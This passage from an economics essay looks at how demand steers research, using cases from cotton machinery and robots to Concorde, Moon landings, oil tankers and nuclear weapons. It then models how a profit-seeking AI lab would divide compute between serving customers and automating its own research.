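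British engineers could respond this fast because they already knew how to build cotton machinery, whereas nobody knew how to build a machine that could pick cotton. Farmers were beginning to harvest grain by machine in the middle of the 19th century, but mechanical cotton picking took almost another hundred years. The Progressive Economics Forum's *What Caused the American Civil War?* (2013) attributes the delay to the difficulty of the job, which one writer compared to picking strawberries by machine, and says it was "not for want of trying". Cheap labour may also have weakened planters' interest in a machine, so this example is less clear-cut than Hanlon's.

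### Scarce workers and robots

Expensive labour can also direct research, as Hicks expected. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) studied countries with ageing workforces. Younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so when they become scarce relative to older workers, manufacturers have more reason to buy robots. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, countries installed about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase between 1993 and 2014 was three per thousand.

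Automation could itself affect how fast a country ages, because having many robots might attract or repel young migrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates alone, and the link between ageing and robot adoption hardly changed. They estimate that ageing explains about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. If the American population had aged as Germany's did, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would be half as large.

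Most of this evidence concerns factories buying machines that already existed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that faster-ageing countries patented and exported more automation technology. They found no similar effect on other technologies, so the explanation is probably not that these countries were more inventive in general. Companies also seem to have planned for ageing in advance, since current and future ageing predicted the number of robots but past ageing did not.

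Automation can change what a company researches. *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift* (Cong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies with high exposure to robots moved their own research toward AI. Automated production generates data that AI research needs, and the shift was larger in companies that produced more data or had worked on AI before. AI patents take more labour than others, so these companies at first spent more on research and produced fewer patents. The number of patents later recovered and grew.

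Cong and colleagues studied the case closest to an AI lab's, in which a technology in daily use redirected the research of the company using it. But the technology was robots that worked in production and supplied data for the research, which people still did.

### Applying the estimates to AI labs

Customers' spending probably affects AI labs' research as it affected drug and energy research, with the quickest results in work that is nearly finished. If accountants want help with tax returns, a lab can train an existing model to provide it. But offering far more money might not lead the lab to discover a better training method any sooner. Delays should be shorter than in medicine because AI models do not have to go through seven years of clinical trials.

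The size of the effect is harder to predict. Most of the elasticities lie between 0.15 and one, but they measure different things, from new drugs to shares of patents, so no single figure can summarize them. They also describe how whole industries divided their research over many years, whereas there are only a few AI labs, and the choices of one or two chief executives could outweigh an average tendency of this size.

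None of these studies covers an industry whose product does the industry's own research. A mill that bought a better carding machine got cleaner cotton but was no better at inventing carding machines. An AI model that writes good code helps the lab's own researchers as well as its customers. The estimates from medicine, energy and cotton leave this effect out, so they could understate how much ordinary customers speed up the automation of AI research.

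## Technologies that stopped advancing when few buyers wanted more

Growing demand can draw research into a field, but buyers can also lose interest in further improvement. Engineers may then stop improving a technology, even if they know how to make it better. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did around 1960.

### The race to build a supersonic airliner

For the first half-century of powered flight, aircraft kept getting faster. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour. The DC-3, the leading airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at around 200, and Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, entered service in 1958 at nearly 600. Military aircraft were faster still. Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in level flight in 1947, and about ten years later the American B-58 bomber could reach twice the speed of sound. In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry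 Stine extended the trend in the magazine *Analog* and calculated that people would travel faster than light by 1982.

Governments expected airliners to become supersonic, as bombers had. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and President Kennedy announced an American rival in June 1963, just after the airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes. A British committee had rejected the economic case for Concorde but still thought the project worth considering, because other countries were going supersonic and might shut Britain out of later markets. The treaty with France imposed heavy penalties for withdrawing, which kept Britain in the project when it later wanted to leave.

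Boeing won the American supersonic airliner contest at the end of 1966 with the 2707, which would carry up to 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. Its swinging wings made it too heavy to cross the Atlantic, so Boeing started again with fixed ones. By the end of the decade, Boeing expected it to weigh 100,000 pounds more than its new jumbo jet, the 747, while carrying two-thirds as many passengers and costing twice as much to buy. Boeing told the government that it no longer planned to put the 2707 into production. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the project had spent more than $800 million and produced a wooden mock-up. Boeing had paid for all of the 747's development but resisted paying even a quarter of the 2707's, so it evidently knew that airlines would buy the 747 and not the 2707.

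Britain and France did finish Concorde. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, shows that ministers expected in 1962 to spend £75–85 million and that Britain's share of the development cost came to £574 million, though inflation explains part of the increase. An earlier answer in Hansard (1981) puts the two countries' total development cost at £1,126 million. Sales did not cover the cost of building the aircraft, let alone developing it. British manufacturers recovered £147 million, or 40%, of the £368 million they spent on production, and French manufacturers recovered 46% of their production costs.

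The manufacturer's history, BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*, lists orders for 74 aircraft from 17 airlines. Most were options that an airline could drop. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs on 31 January 1973, and most of the others had withdrawn by that summer, before the oil crisis made fuel expensive. Of the 20 Concordes built, 14 entered commercial service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. Both airlines needed large government subsidies to buy them.

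Few passengers could afford to fly on Concorde. MPR News' *20 years ago, the supersonic passenger jet Concorde flew for the last time* (2023) puts the price of a return ticket in the 1990s at up to $10,000, or about $20,000 today. According to Airways' *Concorde Makes Final London-NYC Flight*, British Airways carried just over 2.5 million people on just under 50,000 Concorde flights, or about 50 passengers per flight on an aircraft with 100 seats. The airline eventually made a profit between London and New York, but only if the cost of the aircraft is excluded. FlightGlobal reported that sales of premium tickets had fallen by 37% by the time Concorde retired in 2003.

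### Noise, fuel and the value of an hour

Historians can blame Concorde's failure on regulation, physics or a lack of interested travellers. The regulation concerned the sonic boom, the thunderclap-like noise people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft passes. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance with 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, as BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts. More than a quarter of residents said they could not accept repeated booms, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land.

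The ban on supersonic flight over land closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and airlines expected it when they dropped their options to buy Concorde. But the ban did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde linked some of the richest cities in the world, and even there only the London to New York route made money. The ban therefore shrank a market that was already weak. With more routes, manufacturers might have sold enough aircraft to pay for a better second version, so regulation probably did some lasting harm to the technology.

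Fuel was a more basic problem. An aircraft's wings produce lift, which holds it up, while its engines must overcome drag from the air. ASCENT (2019), an American university research programme on aviation and the environment, assumed in one model that a supersonic aircraft gets 13 units of lift for each unit of drag just below the speed of sound but only 8 at Mach 2.2. At the higher speed, its engines must push about 1.6 times as hard to carry the same weight. The extra fuel also leaves less weight for passengers and cargo, which made up about 6% of Concorde's total weight, compared with 20% for a 747. ASCENT (2018) estimates that Concorde burned 0.53 pounds of fuel per seat for each nautical mile, five to seven times as much as an ordinary short-haul airliner of 2005.

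Passengers gained less from each successive increase in speed. The following figures are for the roughly 3,450 miles between London and New York, ignoring take-off and landing.

| Cruising speed | Flying time | Time saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mph | 11.5 hours | |
| 600 mph | 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 1,200 mph | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 2,400 mph | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

Each doubling of an aircraft's speed saves half as much flying time as the one before, and the drive to the airport takes just as long. If Concorde saved a passenger four hours each way and a return ticket cost $4,000 more than a comfortable seat on an ordinary jet, the passenger would be paying $500 for every hour saved. That would make sense for a film star or a banker, but for hardly anyone else.

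Physics and weak demand together explain why airliners stopped getting faster. The cost of going faster rose while the benefit shrank. Plenty of people would have liked to cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours, and Concorde would have been full if its fares had matched the 747's. Manufacturers worked on making travel cheaper rather than faster. A full 707 got 33 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel and a full 747 got 46, while Concorde got 16.

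### Supersonic flight in 2026

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to lift the agency's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land for aircraft whose boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom added nearly two pounds per square foot. The agency says it banned the speed rather than limiting the boom because researchers could not say how much of a boom people would accept. A presidential order requires the FAA to finish its noise standards by June 2027.

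American engineers are trying two ways of making supersonic flight quiet. NASA's experimental X-59 has a long, thin shape that spreads out the shock waves. *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that it has made 41 flights. The company Boom Supersonic flies at a speed and height at which the shock waves bend upward before they reach the ground. This works only between Mach 1.1 and 1.3, according to Aerospace America, so it would shorten flights over land by a quarter to a third. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 people and fly at Mach 1.7 over the sea, which is slower than Concorde.

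Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders. Concorde's history is a reason to discount these orders, and United Airlines has agreed to take its first 15 aircraft only if they meet its requirements. In October 2026, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said Boom would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

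Lifting the ban on supersonic flight over land will not reduce fuel costs. ICCT (2018), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary one. ICCT's *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (2022) raised the estimate to seven to nine times as much per seat and predicted that limits on noise and carbon emissions would eliminate at least 95% of the potential market. According to ASCENT, a supersonic aircraft that met NASA's most ambitious goal for the period after 2035 would still burn more than twice as much fuel as an ordinary airliner from 2005. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, called future demand uncertain even after considering scenarios with unrestricted supersonic flight over land.

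A technology with few buyers of its own can still advance if part of it sells in another market. The main source of money for Boom's new engine is outside the airline industry. Boom has adapted the engine's core, the central part that burns the fuel, for gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. It has $1.2 billion in turbine orders, and its founder, Blake Scholl, says the profits will pay for the airliner. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) reports that engineers first fired a prototype of the core in November 2026.

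### Moon landings, oil tankers and nuclear weapons

The United States government was the only buyer of crewed Moon landings, and it mainly wanted to get there before the Soviet Union. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, in a programme that cost about $25 billion. Once the first crew had returned safely, the government had most of what it wanted. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, although it had already ordered the rockets. A presidential task group proposed bases in space and a landing on Mars in the 1980s, which would have more than doubled NASA's annual budget to between $8 billion and $10 billion. President Nixon chose the space shuttle instead.

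Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. No law forbade going back, and engineers had landed people there six times, so this is a clearer case of missing demand than Concorde. Spaceflight improved in other ways. Uncrewed probes reached every planet in the solar system, and satellite launch companies found buyers who cared about price. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost roughly $50,000 on the shuttle and costs around $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

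Oil tankers grew because larger ships saved oil companies and shipowners money on each tonne carried. A standard American tanker of the Second World War carried about 16,500 tonnes, and by 1976 the largest carried about 550,000. Doubling a ship's volume takes only about 59% more hull steel if the ship's shape and the steel's thickness stay the same. Big ships became even more attractive after 1967, when war closed the Suez Canal and tankers from the Persian Gulf had to sail around Africa. Shipyards in Belfast and Nagasaki built docks large enough for a tanker of a million tonnes.

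No one ordered such a ship. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, the Suez Canal reopened in 1975, and by the mid-1980s the sea trade in crude oil had shrunk by more than a third. Shell scrapped the *Batillus*, one of the largest ships ever built, in 1985 after nine years. The oil trade later recovered, but the giant ships did not return. Most large tankers now carry about 300,000 tonnes, because bigger ones cannot use many ports and straits, and few customers want four million barrels of oil on the same day. Shipowners looked for other ways to save money, such as replacing steam turbines with diesel engines, which burn less fuel.

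The most powerful nuclear weapon was a Soviet bomb that exploded in October 1961 with the force of about 50 million tonnes of TNT, or 50 megatons. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons and reduced the yield by replacing uranium in the bomb with lead, so the larger version would have cost almost nothing more to develop. But the bomb weighed 27 tonnes, so only a specially modified aircraft could carry it, and armed forces had little use for a bigger one.

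An explosion spreads its energy in all directions, so the area it destroys grows more slowly than its yield:

area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)

A 50-megaton bomb destroys about 14 times the area that a one-megaton bomb does, whereas 50 separate one-megaton bombs could destroy 50 times the area. Accuracy is even more valuable against a small, strongly built target such as a missile silo. Military planners compare weapons by yield to the two-thirds power, divided by the square of the typical miss distance, and by that measure halving the miss distance is worth as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

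The American Titan II missile of 1963 carried a nine-megaton warhead and typically missed by about a kilometre. The Peacekeeper missile of 1986 carried up to ten warheads of 0.3 megatons each, which typically missed by about 100 metres. Each Peacekeeper warhead was roughly ten times as effective against a silo as the Titan II's. The largest American test, at 15 megatons, was in 1954, so the United States had lost interest in higher yields well before 1963, when a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and so ruled out testing anything as large as the Soviet bomb.

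### Why these cases can't show how often progress stalls

This section includes these four technologies because they are famous for having stalled. They are evidence that progress can stop for lack of buyers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. For that, a historian would have to list the technologies that were improving quickly in, say, 1960, without looking at what happened next, and then follow them all. The list would include aircraft and hydrogen bombs, but also computer chips, solar cells and wheat varieties, which kept improving for decades.

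Whether a technology stalled also depends on the measure. Airliners stopped getting faster but kept becoming more fuel-efficient, and nuclear weapons stopped growing in yield but kept becoming more accurate. Anyone looking for a stall in hindsight can find one in almost any technology by choosing the right measure. Closely related technologies can also develop differently. While tankers were shrinking, container ships grew from a capacity of about 3,000 standard containers in the early 1970s to more than 24,000 today.

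### Tools that improve their own makers' work

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, help make better machine tools, whereas a faster airliner does not help engineers design the next one. Around 1800 the British engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that could cut accurate screws. Such a lathe uses a long screw to guide its cutting edge, so an engineer could cut a better screw, fit it to the lathe and then cut an even better one.

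This process depended on demand for products other than lathes. The American firm Brown & Sharpe began making sewing machines in 1858 and developed machine tools for its own workshop, some of which it sold to other manufacturers. Gun makers, bicycle makers and later carmakers wanted more precise parts made more quickly, and toolmakers improved their machines to meet that demand. This is the derived demand in Thirtle and Ruttan's chain, in which households' demand for sewing machines creates demand for the lathes used to make them.

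Chip-design software has a similar history. In 1971 Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of their first microprocessor by hand. A leading AI processor of 2024 had about 200 billion, far too many to place by hand, so software places most of them. That software runs on chips designed with its earlier versions. Its makers earned about $20 billion in 2024, around three cents for every dollar spent on chips worldwide. Buyers of phones, games and servers thus paid for the software without knowing it existed.

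Neither loop ran by itself, since toolmakers and chip companies kept hiring engineers. These examples also have the opposite bias from the stalled ones, because they come to mind precisely because the tools kept improving. The docks at Belfast and Nagasaki are a counterexample, where shipyards had equipped themselves to build million-tonne tankers, but this ability was worth little when nobody wanted the ships.

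### Whether more capable AI would lose its buyers

Concorde offered the same journey in less time, and its extra speed drove most buyers away. A more capable AI model can bring in buyers because it can do jobs that earlier models could not do at all, much like an aircraft that can reach new cities. A business that has no use for a model that drafts one invoice might pay a good deal for one that can keep its accounts for a month. Aviation had a similar period when jets made short business trips across the Atlantic practical. Extra speed stopped creating new reasons to fly only later.

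Customers will eventually have enough capability for any single job. A manager who wants summaries of meetings won't pay double for a model that can also prove theorems. Such customers will look for a lower price, as airlines did when they chose the 747. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens (fragments of words). In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that did better than the original GPT-4 when people compared their chat answers.

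In aviation, cheap travel and fast travel required different machines, because the wings and engines that save fuel below the speed of sound work badly above it. In AI, the research that lowers costs and the research that improves capabilities overlap much more. If researchers find a training method that needs half as much computing power, a lab can offer the same model for less or train a better one for the same money. Even customers who care only about price will therefore pay for some of the research that makes models more capable. But some ways of cutting costs, such as shrinking a model or serving it more efficiently, don't make the best model any better.

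Higher capability could still become too expensive. A lab can often get a better answer by letting a model work on a problem for longer, but the extra computing adds to the cost, as fuel did for Concorde. If the hardest jobs always took a hundred times as much computing, few people would pay for them. Demand therefore depends on how quickly the cost falls. ASCENT estimated in 2018 that four decades of better technology would have cut supersonic fuel use per seat by a quarter to a little under a half. OpenAI's price for roughly comparable chat answers fell by a factor of 200 in 16 months. In this respect AI looks much more like computer chips than airliners, and progress seems unlikely to stall for lack of buyers while costs keep falling at anything like that rate.

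Governments could also restrict AI because of harm to people who never bought it, as the FAA did when it banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. That ban applied to every civil operator, since an aircraft makes the same noise whoever is on board. But a rule against selling the most capable AI models would still let labs use them for research.

### Whether a lab's own use counts as demand

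A lab that uses its model to build the next one is much like Brown & Sharpe, which used its own tools to make sewing machines. The lab's own use of the model is a kind of demand, because it takes up computing power that the lab could have sold. The lab can justify better research tools that no customer has asked for, as long as they lead to products people will buy. Saving $100 million on the next training run by using the model for research is as real a gain as $100 million in sales.

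A lab's use of its own AI can't replace customers indefinitely, because the lab needs outside money to pay for chips and electricity. Investors can provide that money for years before sales arrive, much as taxpayers paid for Concorde. They may keep funding the lab for longer than demand alone would justify if they fear that a rival will develop the technology first. The same fear was the British committee's reason for taking Concorde seriously in 1962. Britain and France kept paying until the aircraft flew, but they stopped production in 1979, when no other airline would buy it.

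## How a profit-seeking lab would divide its effort

Economists have not yet modelled how a purely profit-seeking AI lab would choose between its products and its own research. Cunningham and colleagues left that question to future work in September 2026. For now, any answer has to combine the general theory with models built for other purposes.

Two newer papers come close to modeling how a profit-seeking lab would divide its effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that a lab assigns its researchers and chips to research tasks so as to produce the most research. But the model has no customers, and Tadepalli leaves open how a lab would divide its chips between running AI researchers, training models and doing experiments. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes customers, who compete for chips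 with safety research and with research that makes models more capable, but the decision-maker is a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Cunningham and colleagues do apply directed technical change in one place, an appendix about which algorithms labs discover. Recent improvements in AI algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. This may be because labs were adding chips so fast that they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with few chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, labs might start looking for such algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Hicks would have expected this, since chips would then be the scarce input.

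### When research pays as well as customers do

A lab gains by moving compute from serving customers to its own research as long as an extra dollar of compute earns more in research. It should stop when the two uses earn the same. The earnings from research are the extra profits on later models, so the lab has to estimate them in advance.

The following figures are invented. A lab earns $1.40 for every dollar of compute it uses to serve customers. Its next model will add $20 billion a year to its profits from the day it goes on sale. The lab can use another $1 billion of compute either to serve more customers or to run AI agents that help finish the next model sooner.

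Serving customers would bring in $1.4 billion. Each month by which the agents bring the next model forward is worth a twelfth of $20 billion, or about $1.67 billion. To match the customers, the agents must therefore save:

12 months × ($1.4 billion ÷ $20 billion) = 0.84 months

The break-even saving is a little under four weeks. If the lab's managers expect the agents to save six weeks, they should spend the money on research, and if they expect two weeks, they should serve customers. Customers pay straight away and fairly reliably, whereas research may fail. If the managers think the agents have only an even chance of saving any time, the research would need to save at least 1.68 months (about seven weeks) when it succeeds.

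The $1.40 is what the lab earns from the last customers it serves, and the average customer may be worth much more. A lab short of chips would first turn away the customers who pay least per hour of computing. If it kept moving chips to research, it would have to turn away customers who pay more and more, so research would have to match a higher return.

Research also tends to bring smaller gains as a lab spends more on it. In the worked example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double the speed of its research. Suppose this holds for four labs that are each a year away from their next model and differ only in how much they already spend on research compute, and that each adds $1 billion a year to that spending.

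| Research compute already bought, per year | Time saved by the extra $1 billion | Added profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 2.2 months | $3.7 billion |
| $5 billion | 1.0 months | $1.7 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.6 months | $0.9 billion |
| $20 billion | 0.3 months | $0.5 billion |

The two labs with the smaller budgets should make this investment because it earns more than the $1.4 billion that customers would pay, while the other two should serve customers. A lab that follows the rule therefore won't put everything into research, however ambitious its plans, unless each gain makes the next one much easier to get.

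The evidence is mixed on how quickly the returns to automated research fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of each run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. By contrast, *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, found that Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 made more valuable improvements the more computing it used for thinking, across all four levels tested. The two tests set different tasks, so the agents may have reached a limit in one kind of research and not in the other.

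The rule also assumes that a lab can move its chips between uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Gan, but warns that some of the equipment it leases could be badly suited to its later needs. The company also says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply. Even so, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. A company that limits paying customers to make room for research presumably expects the research to earn more.

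That figure covers all of Anthropic's research, including ordinary training runs and experiments that people design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes checking whether a lab is moving compute toward automation by comparing the compute it uses to run models for its own staff with the compute it uses to run them for customers. Growth alone would increase both. Labs probably keep careful records of these amounts, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on them.

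### The pull of the larger market

The fullest argument that labs will earn more from products is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. It estimates that private and public research together drove only 20% of American productivity growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Government statisticians credit research by private companies with 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add about the same again for publicly funded research, based on a separate study, which brings the total to 0.4 points. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

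Erdil and Barnett then note that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on the labour of researchers. They estimate that a 1% increase in labour would raise output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in research would. Even if research caused all the growth that more labour and equipment can't explain, which they doubt, its effect would be only half that of labour. They accept that fully automating research would be very valuable and could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect AI companies to make more money from automating ordinary office work. Their argument applies Acemoglu's market-size effect to all American spending on labour.

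The argument is probably stronger than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, because the ratio counts all researchers, and AI researchers are only a small fraction of them. If labs chose projects by the size of the payroll they could replace, no lab would try to automate AI research.

But a lab doesn't need to sell its research tools to profit from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and builds a tool that makes its research 20% more productive. It can then do the same research for about $8.3 billion and keep the whole $1.7 billion saving. To make the same profit from sales, it would need about $5.8 billion of extra revenue, at $1.40 of revenue for each dollar of compute. The lab can therefore learn very little from research's share of national growth about whether this tool is worth building.

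The lab can also use a discovery in everything it sells. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, treats training as a fixed cost. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run any number of copies, though it must pay for the computing each use requires. A better training method is therefore worth more to a lab with a billion users than to one with a million, which is another case of derived demand.

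Customers therefore compete with research for chips today, but they also provide the profits that make it worth doing. Suppose a boom in demand raises the lab's return on serving customers from $1.40 to $1.75. If the lab expects the boom to end before its next model is ready, research must save 1.05 months to break even, up from 0.84, so the lab should do less of it. If the lab expects the boom to last and to raise the next model's added profit from $20 billion to $30 billion a year, research must save only 0.70 months, so the lab should do more of it than before the boom.

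This fits the evidence from medicine, where lasting demand encouraged early research more than sudden changes in policy did. AI labs work on much shorter cycles, so a boom might need to last only a year or two to encourage research. Erdil and Barnett are right that most of the money is in ordinary work, but a lab may do more research because of that money.

### How much of the gain a lab can keep

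Erdil and Barnett also argue that companies have too little reason to automate research because they can't capture much of its value. Competitors imitate a discovery, customers pay less than it is worth to them, and other inventors build on it for free.

Labs lose much of the value of their products too. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which people said how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots for a time. The value they placed on chatbots was substantially greater than the revenue of the companies that make them. Labs also share their revenue with the businesses that help them sell. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives the example of an AI company that made 47% of its 2025 revenue through cloud marketplaces, where distribution fees were about 16% of sales. The cloud companies that collect such fees may also develop competing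 models. Losing much of the value of their research therefore gives labs a reason to favour products only if they keep more of the value of their products.

How much profit a lab keeps from a new model depends heavily on how quickly rivals can copy it. In the earlier example, the next model added $20 billion a year to the lab's profits for as long as anyone used it. Suppose instead that a rival eventually matches the model and competition then cuts the added profit to $5 billion a year.

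If the rival is developing its own model and will release it next December regardless, the lab can lengthen its lead by finishing sooner. Each month saved is another month without competition, worth $1.67 billion as before. The $1 billion spent on AI agents still has to save only 0.84 months.

If the rival instead works by copying, and always catches up three months after the lab's release, finishing sooner doesn't lengthen the lead. The lab gets three months without competition either way. An earlier release only adds another month at the lower profit, which is worth about $0.42 billion. To break even, the agents must now save:

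12 months × ($1.4 billion ÷ $5 billion) = 3.4 months

If a rival copied the model in one month, this break-even point would not change, but the model's total profit would fall by another $2.5 billion. A lab might then doubt whether to develop the model at all. Copying therefore weakens the case for research most when the lab's own release lets the rival catch up.

A lab that falls behind can lose business quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company must still pay for the computing it has ordered. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing and attributes partly to a period when its models had become less useful relative to its competitors'. Because customers can switch easily, a lead is more profitable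 while it lasts, but the profit ends soon after the lead does.

Labs can delay copying by keeping their methods secret. A drug company must tell regulators what is in its pills, and anyone can take apart a new carding machine. But an AI lab's customers see only its model's answers, which reveal little about how the lab trained it. The lab can also use a research tool for years without giving outsiders access to it.

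The pace of AI research limits what a secret is worth. Suppose a lab secretly finds a way to train its models with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and another that they cut it to a tenth. If rivals progress at the slower rate, they will reach the lab's present efficiency in about seven and a half months without learning the secret. At the faster rate, they will need less than four. Even four months of higher profits can easily pay for a discovery, and a lab that uses the time to make the next one may stay ahead for longer.

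Secrets also leak when researchers change jobs, and a successful release shows rivals which goals are worth pursuing. If the lab sells the model it uses for research, rivals can buy some of its advantage. However, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, a newcomer that knew how a model worked, or even had a copy of it, would still need data centres, private training data and systems for serving customers to compete with the company that made it. The other leading labs already have these, so secrecy probably protects a lab from newcomers for much longer than from its closest rivals.

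For these reasons, developers can capture more of the profit from AI research than from most research, though only for months at a time. A discovery that costs $1 billion and pays for itself within six months is a good investment, but one that takes five years to pay off is much riskier, because rivals will probably have found it or something better by then. Profit should therefore lead labs toward automating research that helps the next model or two, such as testing variations on a training method, and away from slower work on fundamentally new approaches.

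### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett also expect ordinary work to come first because they think research is harder to automate than it looks. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that an AI could do only six, including writing articles and standardizing drug doses, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also had an AI model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as handling physical objects or using complicated software.

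They conclude that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would need to use ordinary computer programs, work with colleagues, manage long projects and often handle equipment. An AI with all these skills could already do most other jobs. Companies would therefore automate much of the general workforce before they could fully automate research.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work almost entirely at a computer. An AI agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results without any physical work. The agent's developers also understand this work better than any other, because they do it themselves. They don't need a regulator's permission to let an AI write code or choose an experiment, as they might if it were treating patients. Mistakes in research also usually do little harm, unlike mistakes in surgery, so an agent may be worth its cost even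 if it proposes nine useless experiments for every excellent one.

AI researchers are also expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training leading models. Suppose an AI agent costs $200,000 a year to run. A lab could save $800,000 a year by replacing a researcher who earns $1 million with the agent, but an accounting firm would lose $150,000 a year by replacing a clerk who earns $50,000. This price effect favours research while capable agents are scarce and costly. As agents become cheaper to run, the much larger number of clerks will matter more.

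Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger for the parts of AI research that resemble other office work. An AI researcher has to keep a project going for months, notice when a result looks wrong and persuade colleagues to change direction. An AI that could do all this could probably run many other long projects. AI research may therefore be fully automated at about the same time as much other computer work.

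A lab can profit long before then by automating part of the job. Tadepalli's model shows how much this could achieve. It treats research as a large set of tasks, in which extra work on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on others. The limit on research output, even with unlimited computing for AI agents, is:

maximum output ÷ output of human staff alone = (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

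Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61. With that value, if AI can do a fifth of the tasks, automation can raise research output to at most 1.8 times what the staff could achieve alone. The limit rises to about 5.9 times if AI can do half the tasks, and about 62 times if it can do four-fifths.

The limit increases because researchers can hand over the automated tasks and concentrate on what is left. Because of this limit, the best use of a lab's compute also changes over time. When AI can do only a few research tasks, a lab soon runs out of useful work for its agents and should sell most of its spare compute. Once AI can do most research tasks, each extra chip can contribute much more to research. A lab that follows profit might therefore serve customers first and switch to research later, even if its aims and customers' demand stay the same.

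The limit weakens the conclusion that Erdil and Barnett draw from the difficulty of automating a whole job. A lab doesn't have to wait for an AI that can replace its best researcher, just as a factory can buy a welding robot without waiting for one that can also inspect the finished car. The limit does not guarantee a high return, however, because reaching it would take far more computing power than any lab has, and agents also need chips for their experiments.

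### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to spread through ordinary work before it transformed research. So far it has changed work at the AI labs much faster than elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

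More code doesn't mean proportionately more progress, because an engineer with an AI assistant may write code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. The executives were also looking back on years when AI models were much weaker than today's. And the forecast was about complete automation of research, which no lab has achieved. It could still prove right about which kind of work AI takes over completely first, but it was a poor guide to where the early changes would be largest.

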